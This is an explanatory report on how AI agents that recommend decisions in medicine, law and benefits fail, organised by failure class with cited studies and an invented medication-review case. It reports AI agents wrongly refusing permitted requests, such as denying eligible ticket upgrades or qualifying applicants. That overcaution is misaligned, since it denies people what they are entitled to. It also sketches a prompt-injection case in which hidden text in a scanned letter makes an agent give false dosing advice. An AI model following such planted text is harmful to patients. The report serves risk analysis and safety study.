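# Failure modes of AI agents that give recommendations in high-stakes settings: categories, validation and use in risk management

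## What a recommending agent is and what counts as a failure mode

A recommending agent is an AI system that gathers information over one or more steps and then proposes a decision for a person to make. Hospitals use them to suggest treatments, law firms use them to build arguments, and banks and public agencies use them to prepare decisions on credit and benefits. A doctor, lawyer or official then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. A failure mode is an observable way the proposal can go wrong, such as an invented fact about a drug or a missing warning. How people sort these failures affects what a hospital can count, what a developer can test for and which safeguards might work.

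The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions used by two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a large language model (an AI model that generates text) directs its own process and tool use. A recommending agent fits Anthropic's definition better because it chooses its own steps but leaves the final action to someone else.

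### Answering, recommending and acting

A recommending agent decides for itself which test results to retrieve and which references to consult, so the person reviewing its conclusion hasn't seen most of what went into it. When a chatbot answers a single question from what the user typed, the user sees the whole exchange. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that receives a goal, splits it into sub-tasks, calls tools, observes the results and repeats, with human oversight far less frequent than the system's actions. This describes well how a recommending agent gathers information, since there may be dozens of lookups and only one review.

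An agent that acts without approval differs from a recommending agent, whose errors remain statements until a person approves the recommendation. Syed and colleagues point out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent with access to a clinical workflow may turn the same error into something hard to reverse.

Researchers have long used scales to grade the range between these cases. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the operator level, the agent may suggest an action but executes nothing until the user approves it, and Feng and colleagues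 think this suits high-stakes work that demands expertise. Recommending agents fit this level only partly. They leave the decision to act to the user, but many plan their own searches, as agents do at the consultant level, while at the operator level the user does the long-term planning.

Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A prescription service in Utah shows how easily that choice can change. The chatbot Doctronic asks patients about their medical history, checks a national pharmacy database, and either renews the prescription or transfers the patient to a doctor (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press). Doctors reviewed every refill order in the first phase of the program, but as of July 2026 the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Removing that review would turn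 the same software from something close to a recommending agent into one that acts on its own.

Approval by a person does not seem to remove whole categories of failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 failure modes and recorded whether a person took part in each of the agent's contributions or the agent proceeded alone. All 12 modes appeared in both groups. The form of the failure differed with autonomy, including how far it reached and whether anyone could undo it. Because the sample includes only publicly reported incidents, it shows that a mode can occur under human involvement but not how often it does.

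### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when a wrong decision does severe, irreversible damage and is unlikely to be caught first. Syed and colleagues rate agent failures by similar criteria (the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and the chance of detection), though they describe the ratings as illustrative judgments. They place healthcare and legal systems in the top tier, where harm is irreversible, and financial account management and hiring one tier lower, where harm is significant but recoverable.

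Detection deserves more weight than that ranking gives it. A bank can reverse a wrongly refused loan only if someone notices the error, and an applicant who would have repaid never appears in the bank's records as a mistake. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) calls the extreme case an "undetectable failure", one that the operator has no means of becoming aware of. The person who approves a recommending agent's proposals is often the only means of detection, and that safeguard is weak if a faulty proposal looks like the sound ones.

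### A medication-review agent

In the invented example used below, a family doctor uses an agent that reviews patients' medicines before routine appointments. The agent can access the patient's record and blood tests, a drug reference database and the clinic's prescribing guideline. It produces a short list of proposed changes, each with a reason and a stated confidence. It cannot prescribe; the doctor signs or declines each change.

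The patient is a 76-year-old woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat and gabapentin for nerve pain. She also buys ibuprofen for a sore knee. Her latest blood test shows her kidney function has fallen to less than half the normal level. Gabapentin leaves the body through the kidneys, so her usual dose now builds up in her blood.

In the correct review, the agent retrieves the blood test, looks up gabapentin in the drug reference, compares her dose with the limit for her kidney function and proposes a lower dose. It also proposes stopping the ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding when taken with apixaban and can damage her kidneys further. The doctor opens the blood test, agrees and signs.

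Now suppose the patient has reported worse pain and the agent skips the drug reference. The agent states that the liver breaks down gabapentin, so her kidney function is irrelevant and the dose should go up. The layout and stated confidence are the same as in the correct review. The doctor is running late and signs the recommendation. The patient takes the higher dose for two weeks, becomes very drowsy, falls and breaks her hip.

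### From cause to harm

The terms used to analyze this accident come from engineering. According to van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, structured methods of risk analysis came into use after the Second World War, largely because of the growth of aviation and aerospace and worries about nuclear power plants. One of these methods was failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects. The Department of Defense's 1980 standard defined a failure mode as "the manner by which a failure is observed" and a failure cause as the basic reason for it. The standard excluded software, so applying its terms to an agent that writes free text extends them. The extension isn't obvious, because free text can go wrong in many more ways than a valve, which can fail in only a handful.

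Medical-device makers added the steps between a failure and an injury. ISO 14971, the international standard that van Vroonhoven's working group maintains, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a "hazardous situation" as a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. In these terms, the faulty review breaks down as follows.

| Link | Meaning | In the faulty review |
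|---|---|---|
| Failure cause | The reason the failure mode occurred | The agent skipped the drug reference |
| Failure mode | The observable way the recommendation goes wrong | A false drug fact and advice to raise the dose |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Gabapentin tablets at a dose too high for her kidneys |
| Exposure | A person meets the hazard | She takes the tablets |
| Harm | Injury or damage to people, property, rights or finances | Poisoning, a fall and a broken hip |

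Two of these entries involve a choice. ISO 14971 counts only damage to health, property and the environment as harm, which would exclude a family wrongly losing its benefits, so the definition here adds rights and finances. Companies also disagree about what to call the hazard. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, the Johner Institute's guide for device makers, gives the example of a software bug that displays the wrong medicine, which a patient then takes and goes into allergic shock. Some companies call the wrong display the hazard, while others reserve the word for the last link before exposure, which is the wrong medicine. The narrower usage fits recommending agents better because incorrect information injures nobody directly, and because it allows the wrong display to be classed as the failure mode. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, notes that English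 speakers may name a hazard after its origin or after the harm they expect from it, as in "drowning hazard", so everyday usage does not settle the question.

The chain can break at any link. If the doctor had checked the drug reference and struck out the advice, the failure mode would still have occurred, but no hazard would have followed. Van Vroonhoven therefore splits the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation arises and the probability that it leads to harm. Harm can also occur when everything works as designed, and a guest column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) gives this as a reason not to rely on FMEA alone.

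Many published lists ignore these distinctions. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) names fifteen failure modes, which include both faults in an agent's output, such as hallucination and overconfidence, and problems that come before the output, such as ambiguous prompts and prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text that the model treats as an instruction. Suppose an attacker has hidden such text in a letter that the clinic scanned into the patient's record. The agent follows it and produces the false claim about gabapentin, and the drug poisons the patient. Anyone using a list that puts prompt injection, false drug facts and overdoses in the same category will count this single incident as three failures.

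Drawing on their practice of auditing AI systems, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) object in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* to catalogs that list "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". Besides causing double counting, a flat list gives an auditor no guidance on which of these to measure, which to probe and which to fix. Work on agents has begun to address this. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, classifies each unsafe run separately by risk source, failure mode and real-world harm. *ATBench* (2026), a set of test cases organized along the same three dimensions, has 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms.

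The three terms from the clinic example show why the separation holds, because each can occur without the other two:

- **Prompt injection** is a cause. The hidden text can reach the agent and change nothing.
- **A false drug fact** is a mode. It can follow from an attack, from an outdated database or from the model alone, and the doctor may delete it.
- **An overdose**, in the sense of poisoning, is a harm. It also happens to patients who misread a label. (If the word means only the swallowing of too many tablets, it names the exposure.)

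Hallucination is harder to classify. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) separates cause, event and impact, as banks do for operational risk, and treats hallucination as a cause. Vinay treats it as a failure mode. *AgentDoG* lists hallucination as an internal source of risk and inaccurate information as a failure mode. The old engineering test of whether the failure can be observed settles most of this disagreement. The doctor can see the false sentence about gabapentin and compare it with a reference, so the sentence is a failure mode. The model's tendency to produce fluent text where it lacks knowledge is a cause, because the doctor never sees that tendency itself.

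### Seven classes of failure

The failures of recommending agents fall into seven classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | In the medication review |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated facts | The agent states as fact something that neither the supplied material nor the world supports | "The liver breaks gabapentin down" |
| Misapplied rules | The agent uses the wrong rule, version, threshold or exception, or matches a rule to the wrong facts | It applies the dose limit for healthy kidneys |
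| Omissions | The agent fails to recommend, ask or refer when it should | It gives no warning about ibuprofen with apixaban |
| Miscalibrated confidence | Stated confidence does not match how often the advice proves right | It attaches "95% sure" to advice that is right seven times in ten |
| Errors that spread through steps | An early error passes into later steps | One misread blood test distorts every dose it checks |
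| Attacks | Someone manipulates the agent's inputs, tools or memory | Hidden text in a scanned letter changes the advice |
| Failures between agent and person | The person over-trusts, misunderstands or cannot check the advice | The doctor signs without opening the blood test |

The last class draws more on research on human error than on FMEA. In Wang and colleagues' summary, that research locates failure in the structure of a person's action. In related work, researchers studied operators who lose track of what an automated system is doing, and people assigned to check automated recommendations who come to accept them without scrutiny.

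The table does not strictly follow the standard set in the previous pages. Attacks are a class of cause, and errors that spread through steps are defined by their route. The table includes both because they call for different safeguards from an ordinary mistake. As a result, the classes overlap and one case may carry several labels. The faulty review has at least two, a hallucinated fact and a failure between agent and person. If hidden text had prompted the false claim, the case would also be labeled an attack.

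When an incident fits several failure modes, Politano wants a single primary event recorded, so that a bank can add up its losses without counting any of them twice. Wang and colleagues let coders assign every mode that the reports of an incident support. In their collection of 695 incidents, five of the 12 modes alone account for 692 labels, so adding up all the labels would count some incidents more than once. Assigning several labels describes more accurately how a recommendation failed, and the statistics remain sound as long as totals count incidents rather than labels.

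## Hallucinated facts and false citations

A statement is a hallucination only if neither the supplied material nor real-world facts support it. If a patient's record wrongly lists a drug and the agent repeats the entry, this is a data error and not a hallucination, because the record supports the statement.

### Four kinds of hallucination

A hallucination can contradict the supplied record, as when the agent reports normal kidney function although the blood test shows less than half the normal level. It can also add something the record does not support, such as a claim that the patient fell last winter when no fall was recorded. Such additions are hard to check because the record is often the only evidence the doctor has available, so the fall counts as a hallucination until someone confirms it.

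The agent may also invent a source, such as a drug trial that never took place, or cite a real source for a claim that the source does not contain. For example, it may cite the clinic's guideline in support of a dose increase that the guideline does not mention.

Contradictions and additions occur at different rates. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that GPT-4 misreported information in 10% of 100 visit summaries and added unsupported information in 42%. Kornblith uses "hallucination" only for the additions. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but a single combined rate would have hidden the fourfold difference. Additions also take more work to catch, because a reviewer can refute a contradiction with one line of the record but has to search the whole record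 to show that something is absent.

### Outdated facts and admitted gaps

If an agent accurately quotes a dose limit from an old edition of the clinic's guideline, the error counts as a misapplied rule, because the agent used the wrong version. Unlike an invented limit, the outdated limit can be traced to a real document, and the clinic can fix the problem by updating its library. An outdated fact is harder to classify when a model produces it from its training without naming a source, because a coder then has to find out whether it was ever true.

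Many researchers don't distinguish hallucinations from other errors. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* counts any recommendation inconsistent with current clinical guidelines as a hallucination, and *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* also includes misleading statements that a model presents with apparent confidence. Under either definition, the same output could become a hallucination when a guideline changes.

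An agent that correctly says it lacks information is not hallucinating, because it makes no unsupported claim. *Trial Files*, which evaluates AI summaries of clinical trials, gives a summary full marks for correctly stating that the original abstract did not report an item. *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, in which a model answered questions about scripted cases, scores "I don't have that information at the moment" as appropriate if the script lacks the answer. But if an agent states that there is no blood test when one is on file, it contradicts the record.

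### True explanations that the source lacks

Suppose the agent explains in the correct review that gabapentin leaves the body through the kidneys. The doctor needs this fact to understand the lower dose, but it is not in the patient's record. Under the definition used here, the statement is not a hallucination because it is true. Some researchers would count it as one. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* defines hallucination as any generated content without support in the reference transcript.

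In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) reject existing annotation schemes that treat every addition to the source text as an error. At a cancer center in Essen, Germany, a board of specialists writes technical treatment recommendations based on the genetics of a patient's tumor, and the researchers had language models rewrite them for patients. Patients need explanations that the board's document doesn't include, such as what a biomarker is, and those schemes would penalize a model for adding them.

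Their own taxonomy sorts each error by type (factual, omission, noise or language), scope and severity. An error's scope is internal if it concerns the board's document and external if it concerns general medical knowledge. An explanation of a biomarker counts as an error only if it is wrong, in which case it is an external factual error.

Seven oncologists applied this taxonomy to 50 documents written by Llama 3.3 70B, with two oncologists reading each document. They found errors in 230 of 1,420 annotated paragraphs, or 16%. For half of the documents, the prompt included examples written by an expert. Ten of those 25 documents contained an error that could harm a patient, compared with five of the 25 written without examples, but the difference was not statistically significant. In six documents, the model copied content from the examples, sometimes recommending a drug that the patient's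 condition did not call for. Because the drug did appear in the model's input, "supplied material" has to mean material about the case at hand for such a recommendation to count as unsupported.

The strict approach is easier to apply, because a coder or a program needs only two texts, whereas Pakull and colleagues needed oncologists who could tell a sound explanation from a wrong one. It also suits documents that serve purely as records. A nursing note that adds a symptom the patient never mentioned is false, however plausible the symptom. With advice, though, the strict approach penalizes the reasons that let a doctor check the advice, so tuning an agent to score well would make it explain less.

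*Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* takes a middle course in its audit of ten clinical reports, using a separate label, "deduction", for statements that are not in the notes but that a clinician could reasonably infer. The choice made in Essen seems better for recommending agents, provided the agent does not attribute its explanation to the record. Coders could also note separately whether the source supports a statement and whether the statement is true, so that other researchers could recalculate the rate under either definition.

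### False citations in court filings

Attribution matters more in law, where an argument draws its authority from what a court decided. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They derived five kinds of error from court cases that discuss such citations, and one citation can contain several kinds. They also tested whether AI agents could find these errors. The last column of the table gives the share of each kind that an agent built on GPT-5 caught.

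| Kind | Example | What a checker needs | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" matches no case | An index of cases | Over 80% |
| Mismatched name | The database number given for *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | An index of cases | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | A citation gives page 511 instead of 514 (an error made for the test) | The decision with its official page numbers | 52.8% |
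| Misquotation | A quotation from *Chambers v. NASCO* does not appear in the decision | The full text | 95.2% |
| Misstated holding | A lawyer cites *Blackwell v. Eskin* on a point it does not address | The full text and legal judgment | 83.2% |

Wrong page numbers are hard to catch mainly because the official page numbers for many US court decisions are available only through two commercial databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis, even though the decisions themselves are in the public domain. Of the decisions that the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. A misquotation is easy to catch once the checker has the full text, because a simple search will show that the words are missing. To catch a misstated holding, someone has to read the decision and judge whether it supports the point.

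The test set, LePhantomCite, contains 1,300 short excerpts. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 of them from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, when AI drafting was unlikely, and planted errors in half of those. Language models wrote the other 300, which are statements of what a case decided. The researchers checked these statements by hand and found that 42 were correct. The agents could search a legal database and the web, and could take up to 30 steps for each excerpt.

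The GPT-5 agent caught 84.4% of the errors overall, compared with 58.2% for the same model without tools, but only 40.8% of the passages the agent flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. A law clerk using the GPT-5 agent would spend much of the day confirming sound citations, and one relying on Claude Code would miss more than a third of the errors. The share of flags that are correct would probably be lower on ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer than in the test set.

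Many false alarms occurred because models treated citations they could not find as nonexistent. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US decisions, failed to return. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often searched elsewhere.

Newer models do not always hallucinate fewer citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures count only invented cases and mismatched names, so they are lower bounds on the share of false citations. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so checking their citations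 takes more work even when the rate is low. Later models, which the study did not test, may do better.

### Claims that a real decision does not support

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave each model the full text of a court decision, so that it did not have to find the decision and only had to judge whether the text supported a claim. The claims were the short notes in parentheses that lawyers put after a citation to explain what the case decided. A language model wrote 3,396 of these notes from 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The decisions support about a quarter of the notes, contradict half, and neither support nor contradict the rest. A contradicted note might change "affirmed" to "reversed" or attribute the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge. A note in the last group might add a plausible prison term that the decision doesn't mention or a precedent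 that it doesn't cite.

Seven models labeled between 81% and 97% of the notes correctly. On average, they accepted 15.4% of the absent claims as supported, against 4.3% of the contradicted ones. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for much of that gap because it accepted 48.8% of the absent claims. Without it, the average for absent claims falls to about 9.9%, still more than twice the rate for contradicted claims. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.7% of the absent claims and 3.4% of the contradicted ones. It may have had some advantage, because Demir and Canbaz used it to extract the real notes that served as patterns for the invented ones.

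One of the notes that misled the models described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law, which covers that offense. Demir and Canbaz label the note unsupported and attribute the models' error to legal knowledge overriding the text. Under the definition used here, the note is not a hallucination, because it is true and a lawyer could derive it from the section number. The strict label is still useful in law, because a model that fills gaps from memory will also do so when its memory is wrong, and a lawyer who presented the phrase as the court's own wording would be misquoting the decision.

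### Seven medical categories

Medical researchers often use "hallucination" for a much wider group of failures. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) deliberately probed 15 models for failures, a method called red-teaming. In most of their tests, AI agents rewrote the questions in response to a model's answers. For hallucination, they instead used a fixed set of prompts and an automated detector with one component for each of seven categories of hallucination.

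| Category in the red-teaming study | Where it falls under the definitions used here |
|---|---|
| False or outdated medical facts | Hallucination, unless the fact was once true |
| Incorrect, misrepresented or fabricated citations | Hallucination |
| Faulty medical reasoning | Often a misapplied rule |
| Neglect, distortion or fabrication of the supplied context | Omission if the model neglects it, otherwise hallucination |
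| Harmful or unsafe recommendations | A possible result of any failure mode |
| Failure to follow instructions | Hallucination only if the model also states something false |
| Other inaccuracies, such as confusing gender with biological sex | Depends on the case |

The seven categories cover most of what a hospital would worry about, but their total is not a hallucination rate in the narrower sense. The largest category, false or outdated facts, also combines two problems with different remedies. These errors appeared in 29% of answers from proprietary models and 49% of answers from open ones, but the figures don't separate invented facts from outdated ones.

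Pan and colleagues tested newer models on 131 prompts from an earlier red-teaming collection, chosen because they had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate every time. They report that on average 74% of the prompts produced a hallucination. The raw rates were lower, at 62.6% for proprietary models and 72.5% for open ones. The 74% figure apparently includes a correction for errors by the hallucination detector, which was right in 81.9% of its test cases. Rates are far lower on more ordinary questions. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* covers 432 answers about heart failure and reports hallucinations in 5.6% to 14.8% of them, depending on the chatbot.

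Models that reason step by step before answering did slightly worse overall than the others in the red-teaming study (68.7% against 64.7%). They made more citation errors (20% against 15.4%) but fewer unsafe recommendations (12.2% against 14%). Pan and colleagues attribute the extra errors to false premises that a model adopts early and then builds on.

### A summary tool inside the patient record

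In a Mount Sinai preprint from August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues measured hallucination in Epic's Inpatient Insights, a tool that hospitals already use to summarize a patient's status inside the electronic record. They evaluated it across a system of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), their automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated. That is about seven of the sixty statements in an average summary.

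The detector agreed with physicians on all but nine statements (96.95%), but that check covered only 295 statements from five summaries. If all nine were false alarms and the same pattern held across the full set, the true rate would be closer to 9%. The rate would also depend on how reasonable inferences are treated, as in the Essen study. Yesil Science describes the flagged statements as fabricated, but a detector's flag alone can't establish that.

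The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the patient's available notes. This may be partly by design, since Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes the product as analyzing recent patient data and highlighting important updates. Most of the clinicians surveyed seem to have been cautious, since only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification, although 97.8% found it easy to use. Checking a summary's statements against the notes will catch hallucinations, but it won't reveal an allergy recorded in a note that the tool never used.

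## Misapplied rules

An agent might misapply a prescribing guideline, a statute or a bank's lending policy. This error often passes the source checks that expose invented citations, because the rule exists and contains the words the agent quoted. To find the error, a reviewer has to reapply the rule to the facts of the case.

### Six steps in using a rule

Suppose a city pays a rent supplement to tenants who work fewer than 16 hours a week. A tenant with more than $10,000 in savings does not qualify, unless the excess is compensation for an injury. An agent takes six steps to recommend whether to pay a tenant, and each step can fail separately.

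| Step | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the rule | The agent picks a rule that governs something else | It applies the rule for homeowners to a tenant |
| Version and jurisdiction | The rule comes from the wrong year or place | It uses last year's savings limit of $8,000 |
| Threshold | The agent gets the number wrong or misreads where the limit falls | It treats 16 hours as "fewer than 16" |
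| Exceptions | The agent ignores an exception or applies one that does not hold | It refuses a tenant whose excess savings are injury compensation |
| Matching facts to terms | The agent counts a fact under the wrong term | It counts her son's savings as hers |
| Drawing the conclusion | The decision does not follow from the agent's own findings | It finds that she meets every condition and recommends refusal |

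The threshold step overlaps with hallucination. If the agent makes up a savings limit of $7,000 and applies it, the recommendation is labeled both a hallucination and a misapplied rule.

An agent can also choose too few rules when a case needs several. In an example from *RuleWeaver* (2026), a set of test questions that depend on linked rules, a model applied several rules about a plan's exposure but left out the one that turns the results into a premium.

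An agent can break a domain's rules by taking a forbidden action or by refusing a permitted one, such as telling customers that they cannot upgrade an eligible ticket. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction in a study of 142 failed runs by agents doing tasks such as changing flights and managing medical records. Together, the two kinds of breach made up 21% of the airline failures with GPT-4.1, 42% with GPT-4.1 mini and 50% with o3. These are 2025 models and the counts are small (three breaches for GPT-4.1). The distinction still matters for audits, because a forbidden action leaves a trace in the booking system and a wrongful refusal usually doesn't.

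Nested exceptions, like the one for injury compensation, seem to produce wrongful refusals in particular. In March 2026, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (*Confidently Wrong*, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the full text of an invented law on certifying spacecraft and 68 cases to decide. It got seven wrong, each time turning down someone who qualified. When the researchers reran those seven cases ten times each, all 70 answers were wrong. A prompt telling the model to check each exemption separately cut the wrongful refusals to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals.

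By April most of the failures had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which is developing a competing rule engine, so they have an interest in showing that language models fail at this. Their finding that the failures came and went without notice is harder to dismiss, and it means a hospital or agency can't rely on a month-old test.

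Models also invoke exceptions that do not apply. *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests whether models can apply written policies to conversations, found that models often rely on a phrase resembling the exception's condition and miss the context that rules the exception out. As the policies became more complicated, errors shifted from the main rules to the exceptions, and then to rules that apply only in certain circumstances.

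### Medication reviews in the NHS

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on nearly the same job as the invented medication-review agent, using real patients' records. The study selected 300 patients from a database of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, deliberately including many complex cases, then dropped 23 because of poor data, leaving 277. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, read each record, listed the problems it found and proposed what to do about them.

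One clinician with expertise in medication safety then graded the output at three levels. Only patients who passed one level went on to the next.

| Level | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the model flag the patients who had a problem? | 206 of 206 (100%) |
| 2 | Did it identify all of their problems correctly? | 121 of 206 (58.7%) |
| 3 | Did it propose a correct intervention? | 71 of 121 (58.7%) |

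The clinician found no problem in the other 71 patients, and the model agreed in 59 of those cases (83.1%). The model recommended the correct intervention for 71 of the 206 patients who needed a change (34.5%), so its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). A clinic that measured only detection would have recorded 95.7% accuracy.

Normand and colleagues traced 178 separate failures and sorted them by reason.

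| Reason | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the facts were uncertain | 51 | Stopping verapamil without finding out why the patient took it |
| Protocol against patient: a standard guideline did not suit the person | 49 | Restarting heart drugs in a very frail woman |
| Protocol against practice: the model misunderstood how care works in the UK | 30 | Treating two tablets that make up one dose as a duplicate |
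| Factual error | 25 | Describing Monomil XL, a heart drug, as an opioid |
| Unsafe sequence of steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

A frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure and chronic kidney disease had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model found relevant guidelines but missed the exception. It treated each stopped drug as a missing prescription and recommended restarting all four. The clinician thought this might be right for a younger, fitter patient but judged that stopping the drugs was appropriate end-of-life planning.

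The patient with two tablets was a 56-year-old woman taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug, at 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The model recommended stopping the smaller tablet. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides, so the model had mistaken a deliberate combination for a duplication error. The researchers had warned in their prompt that duplicate prescriptions are a common way to reach a dose that isn't available in one tablet.

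The five reasons only partly match the classes of failure used here, so the study gives no exact count of misapplied rules. In 42 of the 51 overconfidence cases, the model acted without gathering information first, which is a failure to ask. The claim about Monomil XL is a hallucination. Some rule errors are also in the factual group, including those for 11 patients where the model applied thresholds that contradicted UK guidelines. For example, it gave 20 mg as the maximum dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, for people over 45, when the clinician put the maximum at 40 mg.

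A clinician also graded the harm that would probably follow if someone carried out the recommendations unchecked. The grades were no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. One case was potentially severe (stopping the verapamil), and none was likely to be fatal. The paper presents these as shares of the 178 failures, but no whole number out of 178 gives 43.5% or 7.5%. All the percentages fit a total of 147 (71, 64, 11 and 1), which is also the number of patients who did not get a fully correct output, so the grades probably describe patients rather than failures. If so, 12 of the 277 patients, or 4.3%, received advice that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

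Several features of the study limit what these figures show. The model received only coded entries, without free-text notes or complete hospital records, so it often lacked information about a patient's wishes or a specialist's reasons. Some failures that look like poor judgment may therefore come from missing information. The prompt also required specific actions and ruled out vague referrals, which may have encouraged overconfidence.

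The clinician saw the model's output while judging each patient, which may have biased the judgments toward it. To estimate this effect, the study ran the model ten times per patient and measured how often the output changed between runs. It calculated that a repeat run would match the clinician on at most 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the output the clinician had seen. The 100% detection rate is probably the least reliable figure in the study, because the clinician could easily have missed the same problems as the model.

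Having only one reviewer also meant that nobody checked the grading. The model recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease, and the clinician marked this as an error because her predicted ten-year risk was 7.8%, below the 10% threshold for treatment. On the facts given, the clinician seems to have applied the wrong rule, because that threshold is for people who do not yet have cardiovascular disease, and UK guidance recommends statins for those who do.

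Finally, gpt-oss-120b is an open model from August 2025 and is much less capable than current models. It answered in a single pass without looking anything up, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. An agent with a drug reference might avoid many of the factual errors. The 46.9% figure is therefore weak evidence about current systems. The five reasons are likely to remain relevant, since each describes a kind of mistake that a better model could still make.

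### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An agent can also misapply a rule and still reach the right answer. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 3,414 questions on Chinese law. It sorts errors into 27 subclasses in two layers. The first layer has 19 kinds of error about the law, such as citing the wrong paragraph or omitting an exception. The second has eight kinds of error in the agent's process, such as misreading a search result or settling on a conclusion too early. The paper calls all 27 "hallucinations", but under this report's definitions most of the first layer consists of misapplied rules.

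These definitions help separate stating a rule from applying it to the facts, two steps that are easy to confuse. Under the doctrine of apparent agency, a deal that someone made in a company's name without authority can bind the company, provided the other party acted in good faith. An AI agent misstates this rule if it says the doctrine requires fault, and misapplies it if it states the good-faith requirement correctly but then finds good faith in a party who knew that the person lacked authority. A lawyer could catch the first error with a textbook alone but would need the case file to catch the second.

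Zhou and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and workflow and used a language model to check each full trajectory against a list of possible errors. Even the best combination made at least one error in 89% of its runs. When agents answered a closed question correctly, an average of 68% of their trajectories still contained a legal error, and 37% contained a process error. The share with a legal error stayed between 61% and 78% across systems, while the share with a process error ranged from 7% to 85%.

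These rates don't represent everyday use, where a lawyer's queries would include many easier questions. Zhou and colleagues kept a closed question only if six models had each failed it on all four attempts, and the 68% comes from those questions. Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses, since wrong reasoning can lead to the right option in a multiple-choice question.

The automated checker may have inflated the rates too. Its decisions matched those of human experts in 86.9% of the cases they reviewed, and because the rates count any run with at least one error, a few false alarms can raise them substantially. If a checker made 19 independent checks per run and wrongly flagged 5% of sound items, 62% of flawless runs would appear to contain an error. False alarms at that rate would not explain the whole result, though, because on average the agents triggered between 26% and 36% of the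 legal subclasses in each run.

An agent that gives a wrong reason for its recommendation has failed, even when the recommendation is right. A lawyer, for example, reads the reason to decide whether to accept the recommendation, and may repeat that reason in court.

### Bad inputs, misapplied rules and close calls

An agent may decide wrongly because its facts are wrong or because it misapplies a correct rule. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separated these causes using poker, where a computer can check every decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated chance of winning and its "pot odds", the amount needed to match the bet as a share of the pot after that amount is added. It then restated a rule and gave a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than five percentage points above them, and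 otherwise call (match the bet).

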